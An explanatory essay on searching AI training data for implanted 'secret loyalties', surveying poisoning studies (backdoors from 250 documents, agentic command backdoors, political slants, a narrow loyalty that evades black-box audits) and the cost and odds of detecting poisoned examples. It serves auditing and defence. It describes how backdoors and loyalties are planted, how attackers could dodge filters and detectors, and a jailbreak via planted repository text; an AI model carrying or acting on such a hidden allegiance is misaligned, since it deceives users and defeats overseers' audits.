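# Searching AI training data for implanted allegiance

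## What is implanted allegiance, and where in training can it enter?

An AI model has an implanted allegiance if someone has used its training data to make it favour a particular person, party, company or state, called the principal. The favour can range from a kinder tone towards one political party to a hidden disposition to help one executive gain power.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are vulnerable to implanted allegiance because nobody writes their behaviour down as rules. A developer feeds a model text and scores, and the model's internal numbers (its weights) shift to fit them. An inspector can't point to a line of code that produces the resulting habits. Training data is easier to inspect, since most of it is text that people and software can read. A natural proposal is therefore to give the data to auditors and have them look for whatever produced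 the allegiance. How well this works depends on which data they receive and, more than one might expect, on who prepared it.

### How a developer makes a model

Most AI companies publish little about their training data, so real dataset sizes have to come from the few developers that publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on one fully open family of models, acknowledges that such openness is getting rarer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another open family, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and gives counts for each dataset. The table gives figures for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before it answers. A token is a word or a piece of one.

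| Stage | What the data looks like | Size | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code, encyclopedia articles | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents | 76% from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web |
| Midtraining | Mathematics, code, questions with answers, worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents | More than half from AI models |
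| Example conversations | A request and an answer to imitate | About 2.27 million examples | Prompts mostly from public collections, answers mostly from two Chinese models |
| Preference labels | A request with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs | A strong and a weak version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | A request and a way to score answers | 104,869 prompts | Public collections, with automatic checkers and an AI judge |

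These are modest numbers by commercial standards: Qwen 3 used about six times as much training text.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely, trillions of times over. Olmo 3 started with 252.6 billion crawled web documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, non-English pages and junk left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Software then sorted these into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 grades of quality. The developers set each topic's share, called its mixture weight, by training many tiny models on different mixes and seeing which mixes did best on tests, so whoever picks the tests indirectly picks the mix. They included the highest-quality pages up to seven times. Reading the final mix at one document per second would take about 123 years.

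Midtraining is a shorter stage with richer material. Much of it is synthetic data (text written by AI models), and several of the datasets consist of reasoning from other companies' models, including Google's Gemini. The model then trains on long documents, which completes what developers call the base model. Training up to this point uses over 90% of the total computing.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, and it begins with example conversations. For Olmo 3, the developers took prompts from public collections, including real people's chats with earlier bots, and had Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 write most of the answers. Answers written by another model can carry that model's opinions. The developers evidently saw this risk, because one of their filters removes examples whose reasoning reflects "Chinese political values". They also included 290 prompts about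 the model's own identity, roughly one example in 7,800. Those prompts are innocent, but they show how small a deliberate addition can be.

A preference label records that a human or AI rater preferred one answer to another. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers instead had a strong Qwen model and a very weak one answer each prompt, and marked the strong model's answer as better without having a rater compare the two. Training then moves the model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. Other developers use such labels to train a separate reward model, whose scores guide the next stage of training.

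That stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Conversation is harder to score, and about a fifth of the Olmo 3 prompts are general chat, some of it from a collection that includes political debates. For these prompts, another model, Qwen 3 32B, scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer to compare it against. An auditor who received only the 104,869 prompts would not see how the answers were scored.

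### From a coup report to a definition

Concern about loyalty, as distinct from bias or sabotage, took shape in April 2025. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. One route uses systems that appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else. In the scenario that worries them most, a chief executive has replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds its successors the same way, and eventually an army buys the resulting systems. In 2025 they thought it would still be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because doing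 so took so much technical work. They expected the automation of AI research to remove that protection.

About a year later, Lamerton and Roger (2026) created small specimens for study in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* by giving openly available Qwen models a narrow loyalty to one politician. Kwon and colleagues (2026) then proposed a research agenda in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They call for building many kinds of reproducible specimens and testing existing defences on them. They also ask which attack routes work in practice, whether an attacker could corrupt the safety monitors too, and whether anyone can find and remove an implanted loyalty.

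Under their definition, a model is secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests, someone caused this on purpose, and nobody has disclosed it to operators, auditors or users. Disclosure matters because customers, competitors and the press can respond to an allegiance they know about. If a company announces that its assistant will recommend the company's own products, the loyalty is overt. Intent is hard for an auditor to judge, because the same text in a corpus could be there by design or by accident. For example, when xAI's Grok turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before some political answers, the company called the behaviour unintended.

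Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways in which secret loyalties differ. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from a single trigger fixed by the attacker to cases where the model assesses every situation for itself. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one fixed act to whatever it chooses.

Implanted behaviors differ in how widely they activate and in how wide a range of actions they produce. A chatbot with a political slant might describe one party's tax plan a little more warmly than the rival plan, whoever asks. The slant activates on any question about the subject, but it changes only the wording, and only slightly. A coding assistant with what researchers call a backdoor might write a security hole only when a certain phrase appears in the file, so both its trigger and its action are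 narrow. A general loyalty is broad in both respects. For example, an assistant in a ministry might serve a company's chief executive in whatever way the day's task allows, leaving a rival's bid out of a summary on Monday and recommending a friendly official on Thursday, without anyone having specified either act in advance.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider the slant the least dangerous of these because evaluators can expose it by asking many political questions. That seems right, though they concede people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor can stay dormant through every test. Banerjee and Aarne fear a general loyalty most. They judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme on anyone's behalf but might soon be able to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post of May 2026, expects a serious risk "probably within a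 few years" and links it mainly to the point when AI systems can train their own successors.

### Outsiders, insiders and developers

An outsider can plant text on the public web and hope that a crawler collects it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. But an outsider cannot know which pages will be kept for training or how they will affect the model. About one in eighty of the web documents that Olmo 3's developers started with reached the final mix, and many of the others were duplicates.

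Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, such as an employee with a grievance or one recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Insiders can study the filters before they act. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks to come from outside. Outsiders can still influence some of it, because some developers train on users' ratings and, as Olmo 3 shows, much post-training material can come from public collections.

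If an outsider or rogue employee tampered with the training data, the developer has good reason to share its original files and access logs with the auditor, since the tampering harmed the company too. This changes if the company's leaders are responsible. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and pressure internal reviewers. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk.

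An auditor has to rely on the developer, which decides what counts as training data, exports the files and keeps the records used to check them. The developer may not need to add an incriminating document, because ordinary choices give it so much influence over the model. Olmo 3's development involved a filter on political values, a decision about how much of the corpus goes to politics and the choice of an AI judge for conversation. The reasons for these were legitimate, but a developer with worse motives could give the same reasons.

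An executive might still leave a trace when giving the order. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers will have automated AI researchers do the technical work and will have to instruct them in something close to plain language. Monitoring logs of those conversations would then be a good defense against an engineer, but it would help against a chief executive only if someone else controls the logs.

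### What auditors may receive

At a minimum, an auditor can question the model, which is called black-box access. Lamerton and Roger tested this kind of audit by giving auditors increasing amounts of advance knowledge, from very little up to the principal's name and the fact that certain conditions trigger the loyalty. Asking the model outright about a secret loyalty never worked. In another technique, the auditor starts the model's reply with half a sentence admitting to a secret loyalty and lets the model finish it. With the knowledge a real auditor could expect to have, the auditors could not tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

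An auditor with white-box access also receives the weights and can look inside the model, for instance for signs that it treats one person differently from comparable people. Because allegiance is to a particular principal, the auditor has something specific to look for. But any large model holds a lot of information about a famous politician, and that knowledge is not easy to distinguish from allegiance.

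Access to training data can mean several things. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, scores them on whether they report the size of their data, its languages and its subject areas. It rightly treats direct third-party access to the data as a separate item, because a breakdown by language would not help an auditor find a few hundred planted documents. Forethought asks for more. It wants auditors to have access to model internals and training data, and ideally to the code that trained the model and generated its data, the full history of changes to that code, and relevant logs. Where a company refuses outsiders this much access, Forethought would accept a deeper audit by internal teams and a shallower one by outsiders. That fallback is weakest in the case Forethought worries about most, where the company's own leader is the culprit.

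Searching the training data is attractive because it can work even when the model shows no sign of its allegiance. A backdoor can stay dormant through a million test questions, but the examples that taught it, called poisoned examples, were in a file during training. The list of suspects is also short. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if every technical insider at the leading companies is included. The short list probably helps less with searching data than with questioning the model, because heads of state appear throughout an ordinary web crawl.

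Teaching a model a general loyalty probably takes more examples than teaching it a simple backdoor, which would give a search more to find. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who builds a backdoor fixes the behaviour, whereas one who builds a loyalty sets a goal and leaves the model to choose the actions. To act on that goal, the model has to learn who the principal is, what would serve them and when it is safe to act. The essay acknowledges that the amount of data needed is uncertain and that models can learn some traits from examples that look unrelated to them. For simple backdoors, researchers have measured the amount, and it is very small.

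## How few examples can implant a loyalty?

Researchers used to measure poisoned data mainly as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. Three of the four behaviours they tried to implant survived post-training. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be almost 6 billion tokens, or about 4 million documents of average length, and an outsider would struggle to get that much text into a crawl.

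In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the poisoned share of the training data was the right thing to measure. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual number of tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

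The documents taught each model a simple backdoor, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally. The team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A rise of 50 means visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents.

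The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest model was not much harder to poison, even though it trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, so the poisoned share of the corpus did not decide the outcome.

### Why the count mattered more than the percentage

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which can offset the dilution. Another reason is probably that clean text almost never contradicts the backdoor. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary documents, so a billion more of them teach the model almost nothing about what should follow the phrase.

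Another of the team's experiments separated the effects of count and share more directly. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, partway through pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. But the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

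The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, which the team taught to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted this curve:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

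n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, which raises the success rate. The number needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the requirement by three or four poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the curve is little more than a guide to the trend.

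Percentage is still the natural unit when the harm is a loss of general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss roughly followed a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. That fits the explanation above, since general quality depends on the whole corpus and every clean document helps to repair it.

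A preference for a well-known company could resemble either case. It has no rare trigger, and ordinary text about the company might pull the model back. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They set the poison as a percentage of the training data, but larger models had larger corpora, so the number of poisoned tokens also has to be calculated. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model's preferences by 9.5 percentage points. About 280,000 moved a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, despite being only a tenth as large a share of its corpus. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. So, at least before post-training, the number of poisoned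 tokens seems to predict a simple preference better than their percentage does.

An attack that needs only a few documents is more feasible for an outsider. A developer could add a million documents to its own corpus as easily as 250, but using fewer leaves less for an auditor to find.

### What further clean training did

Training on clean data after the poison weakens these backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language switch faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, the backdoor had almost gone after 100,000 clean examples. Training aimed at the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. They don't claim that a backdoor from their 250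 documents would survive a realistic post-training process.

Models also forget ordinary text that they have seen only a few times. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments inside a single training run of 210 billion tokens. One put the answers to test questions in the corpus. Four repetitions raised the final model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. Another experiment suggested that text from late in training has a stronger effect on the final model. An auditor with limited time might therefore start with the last stages, which are also far smaller than pretraining.

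But forgetting protects a model only if someone honest controls the later training. The effect of an outsider's documents has to survive the developer's later training, whereas a developer who wants the loyalty also chooses the post-training data and can test before release whether the behaviour remains.

### Behaviour closer to a loyalty

Producing gibberish after a trigger is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could teach a model, and it requires none of the judgement that a loyalty does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the 250-document result does not show that so few documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model.

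In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) went further by implanting an action. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered the trigger.

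The implant survived every stage of post-training and grew stronger with model size. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every request and counted the request as a success if any attempt produced the command. With a trigger that occurred naturally in users' requests, the smallest model succeeded on 13.1% of requests, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. With a rare trigger hidden in accompanying material, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary ability tests.

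Hu and colleagues also tested less poison on the largest model, using the rare trigger. At a share of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent still issued the command on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and a share twenty times larger produced only 0.8%, so the exact rate is unreliable. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ in several ways, and only Hu and colleagues carried out post-training, but the difference in success rates is a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every attack.

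Preferences survived less well in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Before post-training, their largest model chose the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons with 0.1% of its training data poisoned, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with size. Zhang and colleagues, who also poisoned 0.1% of the data, had found that product preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues' results may differ from Hu and colleagues' because ordinary conversations retrain how a model compares things in general but rarely affect what it does after a particular trigger. Nobody has yet tested that explanation in these experiments.

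Poison added in post-training avoids much of this problem, and it can work in very small amounts. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples and tried to make it answer negatively about Joe Biden. Without poisoned examples, the model gave no negative answers to their questions about him. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of its answers were negative, and with 52, the share rose to 40%. With 520, it reached only 44.5%, partly because some questions left no room for criticism.

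A political slant took fewer examples to teach than a fixed line of code, even though the slant affects answers to every question about its subject. Yan and colleagues needed about 260 examples before the model began inserting the line into its Python programs. The model could presumably already criticise a politician, so it needed little further training, whereas the code had nothing to do with the user's request. The model's existing opinions also affect how far its answers shift. With 520 examples, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained much more about abortion. The effect of training the model to favour Biden was hard to measure, since 82.5% of the clean model's answers were already positive and 520 examples raised that to 93%.

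More recently, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reported that fine-tuning on sets of 10,000 examples could shift models towards many of 30 public figures, and larger models towards more of them.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* provides the best available comparison between a backdoor and a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer a fixed phrase with a declaration of love for a politician. The model began to do this after about 640 examples and did it every time by 896. Training the narrow loyalty with the same method took about 60,000 conversations, roughly seventy times as many, and the model still acted on it in only about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it.

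Some of the 60,000 conversations trained the model to refuse to help when the politician was the wrong one or the right conditions were absent. A version trained without these cases acted on the loyalty more often, in 77% of tests, but it also acted for other politicians in 19% of the tests for that behaviour. The amount of data an attacker needs therefore depends on how selective the loyalty has to be, as well as on how complicated the action is. Since Lamerton and Roger also used a training penalty to keep the model close to its normal behaviour, 60,000 conversations may be well above the minimum.

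Dilution made little difference here too. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models, each with about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples, and added enough ordinary conversations to bring the poisoned share down to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. The loyalty activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of tests, differences small enough to be due to chance. This is further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, now for a loyalty, though the shares tested span only a fourfold range.

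### The amounts compared

Where it helps the comparison, the table gives the share of the training data. "Survived" means the behaviour was still measurable after clean post-training.

| Study | Stage | Behaviour | Poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, 0.00016% of the largest corpus | Worked at all four sizes |
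| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 examples, 0.05% to 9% | Over 80% success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | About 1 million tokens, 0.001% | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference for a product | Up to 100 million tokens, 0.1% | Survived |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference for a company | About 52 million tokens, 0.1% (largest model) | Mostly disappeared |
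| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Fixed command after a trigger | About 500,000 documents, 0.1% | Survived: 10.5% or 92.7% in the largest model, by trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Fixed command after a trigger | 2,500 documents, 0.0005% | Survived: 1.4%, one run |
| Yan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hostility to a politician | 52 examples, 0.1% | 40% negative answers |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning | Fixed sentence after a trigger | Under 900 examples | 100% success |
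| Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning | Narrow loyalty to a politician | About 60,000 conversations | About 70% activation |

The 250-document figure is the safest to apply to frontier models, if the claim is only that a few hundred documents can put a simple backdoor into a base model. The number of documents needed stayed flat while the training data grew more than twentyfold, and another increase of that size would match Olmo 3's corpus. Whether the backdoor would survive into a finished commercial assistant is much less certain.

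Hu and colleagues' results make it plausible that larger models retain a triggered action better, but their largest model was only about seven times the size of their smallest, and all three trained on the same amount of text. The success rates can't be extrapolated, and neither can the exact fine-tuning counts, which depend heavily on the training settings. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, changing how strongly the model updated on each example raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

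The figure for a loyalty can't be extrapolated to larger models or to a general loyalty. Larger models might learn a loyalty from fewer conversations, although Lamerton and Roger got almost the same activation rate at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. A general loyalty might need many more, but none of these experiments tried to implant one. Nobody knows the smallest set that would work, so an auditor who has ruled out a poisoned set of 60,000 conversations has not ruled out a loyalty.

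## What are the odds of finding the examples by searching?

Suppose someone has planted 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents reliably gave their models a simple backdoor, and their largest model was trained on a corpus of this size. If a typical document is 1,000 tokens long, the corpus holds 260 million documents, and about one in 1.04 million is poisoned. The auditor has all the files but does not know what the poison looks like or whom it serves.

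### Reading documents at random

The simplest search is to draw documents at random and read them. Each draw has a chance of p = 250/260,000,000 of hitting a poisoned document, so the chance of drawing n documents and missing every time is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the chance of finding none has to fall to 5%, which happens when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The auditor therefore has to read about 3/p documents, or 3.1 million. At three minutes per document and 1,800 working hours a year, that would take one person 86 years.

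The same rule works for any dataset. If one document in every n is poisoned, reading about 3n documents at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has 3.87 billion documents, so if 250 were poisoned, a 95% chance of finding one would require reading about 46 million. Random reading gets harder as corpora grow, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely increases.

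Post-training data can be much easier to search. If the 60,000 conversations behind Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty were among Olmo 3's 2.27 million example conversations, about one in 38 would be poisoned. An auditor who read about 110 conversations would probably find one, though some of the 60,000 only teach the model to refuse and would look harmless. If a political slant were implanted with 52 examples, the auditor would have to read about 130,000 conversations for the same chance of finding one.

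### Scanning everything with a detector

A detector is a program that examines every document and flags the suspicious ones. Its recall is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it flags.

An auditor looking for evidence of tampering needs to find only one poisoned document. If there are 250 and the detector flags each with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^250. With a recall (r) of 1%, that chance is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%.

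Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector will flag 260,000 harmless documents along with two or three poisoned ones. The 92% means little by itself, since flagging a random 1% of the corpus would give the same chance. A useful detector has a recall well above its false-positive rate. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is how many times more common poisoned documents are among the flagged documents than in the whole corpus.

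In this example, the flagged pile is ten times richer in poisoned documents, but the auditor would still have to read nearly all of it, which would take about seven years. If recall rose to 50% at the same false-positive rate, the pile would contain 125 poisoned documents. The auditor could then read 6,200 flagged documents at random in about two months and have a 95% chance of reaching at least one poisoned document.

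### Why filtering is harder than auditing

A developer that filters its corpus before training has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, because the model still learns from any that remain. Removing 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but an attacker who expects a filter can plant more.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much more poisoned text an attacker would need if the training data were filtered, using a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text. They assume that a backdoor takes 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the training text. If it removes 99%, 29 million tokens would be enough.

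Banerjee and Aarne multiply correctly but use the wrong document length, 1,150 tokens. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680, which raises the two totals to 420 million and 42 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne may have got 1,150 by adding the average lengths of two parts of each document, 500 characters and 650 tokens, despite the different units. The correction doesn't change their conclusion, since the attacker needs 250,000 or 25,000 documents either way. A weaker point is their assumption that 250 documents would still be enough in a corpus 385 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes harmless text, though they acknowledge that real filters would remove a lot of it.

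For an auditor, the same numbers are encouraging. If an attacker plants 250,000 documents to get 250 past the filter, the filter catches the other 249,750. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and documents of 1,000 tokens, it would also remove about 100 million harmless documents. An auditor who read 1,200 of the removed documents at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. So a filter that fails to protect the model can still expose the attack, if the developer keeps the removed documents and lets the auditor see them.

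False alarms also matter less for a filter. Losing 0.1% of a corpus by mistake does a developer almost no harm, whereas an auditor has to pay someone to examine the 260,000 documents. It therefore makes sense for a filter to flag documents on weak evidence, so that it catches as much poison as possible, and for an auditor's detector to require stronger evidence.

### When the detector misses all of them

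The 92% figure holds only if the detector has 250 independent chances. If the poisoned documents all share a feature that makes the detector miss them, it has only one. A detector that catches every document in one attack out of a hundred, and none in the other ninety-nine, still has an average recall of 1%, but its chance of finding anything in a given attack is 1% instead of 92%.

In some published results, a detector catches either all of the poisoned examples in a dataset or none of them. *Phantom Transfer* tested a detector based on word frequencies on two poisoned datasets from earlier work, giving it clean data for comparison. It flagged every example in one dataset and none in the other, for an average recall of 50%. If each document had an independent 50% chance of being flagged, at least one hit among 250 would be practically certain, but here the result depended on which attack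 the detector faced.

A developer that prepares the poison itself can run the published detectors on it before an audit. Auditors could combine detectors that look for different things and keep some of them secret. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar secrecy for developers' filters and suggest testing those filters by planting known malicious samples. An auditor could do this in a copy of the corpus. If a detector flagged all 300 planted documents of one kind, the auditor could be 95% confident that its recall for that kind was at least 99%. The test would show nothing about kinds of poison the auditor had not thought of.

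### Phrase indexes and keyword lists

An auditor who suspects a particular phrase, such as a trigger, can find every occurrence of it almost at once. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that lists every position in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another, and the software finds the first and last much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index can also return the documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as a politician's name together with any of several policies.

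That index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 1.8 terabytes for the example corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the original text by compressing the text and the index together. Searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a very long phrase. One machine with 128 processors indexed the Pile, a public corpus somewhat larger than the example, in 1.3 days. Ettinger and colleagues paid about $11 an hour for large cloud machines, and at that price indexing 260 billion tokens would cost less than $300.

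A phrase index finds only documents containing phrases the auditor thinks to search for. It is probably most useful after the auditor has found one of the implanted documents, because documents written to the same pattern tend to share wording, and searching for that wording could find many of the other 249.

A keyword list is a broader search. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used one to find text related to biological weapons, with the aim of removing it from a corpus of 410 million documents. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers, and the filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to find. It flagged 8.42% of the corpus, which in the example would be 22 million documents.

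The team then ran only the flagged documents through a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. At a strict setting, this second stage cut the flagged share to 0.94%. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors (GPUs) for 550 billion tokens, and used less than 1% of the computing that went into training their model. At that rate, the example corpus would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, or about $4,000 if a GPU costs $3 an hour.

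Keyword lists are better at finding biology text than expressions of loyalty, because virologists use terms that hardly anyone else does, while someone praising a politician uses ordinary words. An auditor is also unlikely to have anything close to 198,000 labelled examples of the loyalty they are looking for.

### Word counts and embeddings

An auditor with no particular phrase in mind can use software to find words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a trusted corpus of the same kind, and flag the documents containing them. *Phantom Transfer* includes a test of this method on a crude backdoor whose examples contained an invented word. The detector flagged all of those examples and none of the harmless ones around them, but it also flagged 3.6% of a separate clean dataset. Counting words is cheap. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on a rule-based pass over their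 web pool, which was hundreds of times larger than the example corpus.

This comparison gets harder as the poisoned text gets rarer. A trigger that appears once in each of 250 documents accounts for about one token in a billion. Many misspellings, usernames and product codes are about as rare. The auditor also needs a reference corpus that the developer did not help choose.

Embedding search finds documents by meaning rather than wording. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and documents about similar things get similar lists. The auditor can write an example of a suspicious document and retrieve the closest matches. Software can also sort the embeddings into clusters without an example, and the auditor can inspect small, tight clusters or documents that fit into none.

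*DS@GT at LongEval* (2025), a paper on web search, reports embedding about 2 million documents in 21 hours on one GPU of a type released in 2017. At that speed, embedding the example corpus would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, or about $8,000 at $3 an hour. Newer GPUs would take less time.

Searching for oddities without an example has a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever departs from it, on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. Most versions of the detectors found no poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked ordinary and were on topic, so the detectors had little to flag. The poison was about 20,000 times more concentrated in this test than in the example corpus.

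*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a more successful filter for training data in mixed media, such as images with text. The filter compares how examples rank on several features. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it flagged 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average, and never fewer than 90%, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Three rival filters flagged an average of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poisoned examples in the same datasets. The method may not work as well on text alone.

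Crudely poisoned documents may never reach the auditor, because developers routinely discard low-quality pages. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier from Nvidia labelled all of the study's poisoned documents as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise them, though a developer who wanted such documents to get through the filter presumably would.

### Screening by a language model

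A language model can read each document and judge whether it looks like an attempt to implant something. *DS@GT at LongEval* gives a May 2025 price of 10 cents per million input tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0. At that price, reading the example corpus would cost $26,000, plus the cost of repeating the instructions with every document. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would cost nearly $600,000.

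A very small model is cheaper. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) used a model with half a billion parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents by subject, type and quality in about 90,000 GPU-hours. At that speed, 260 million documents would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, or $3,000. But judging why someone wrote a page is harder than sorting it by subject.

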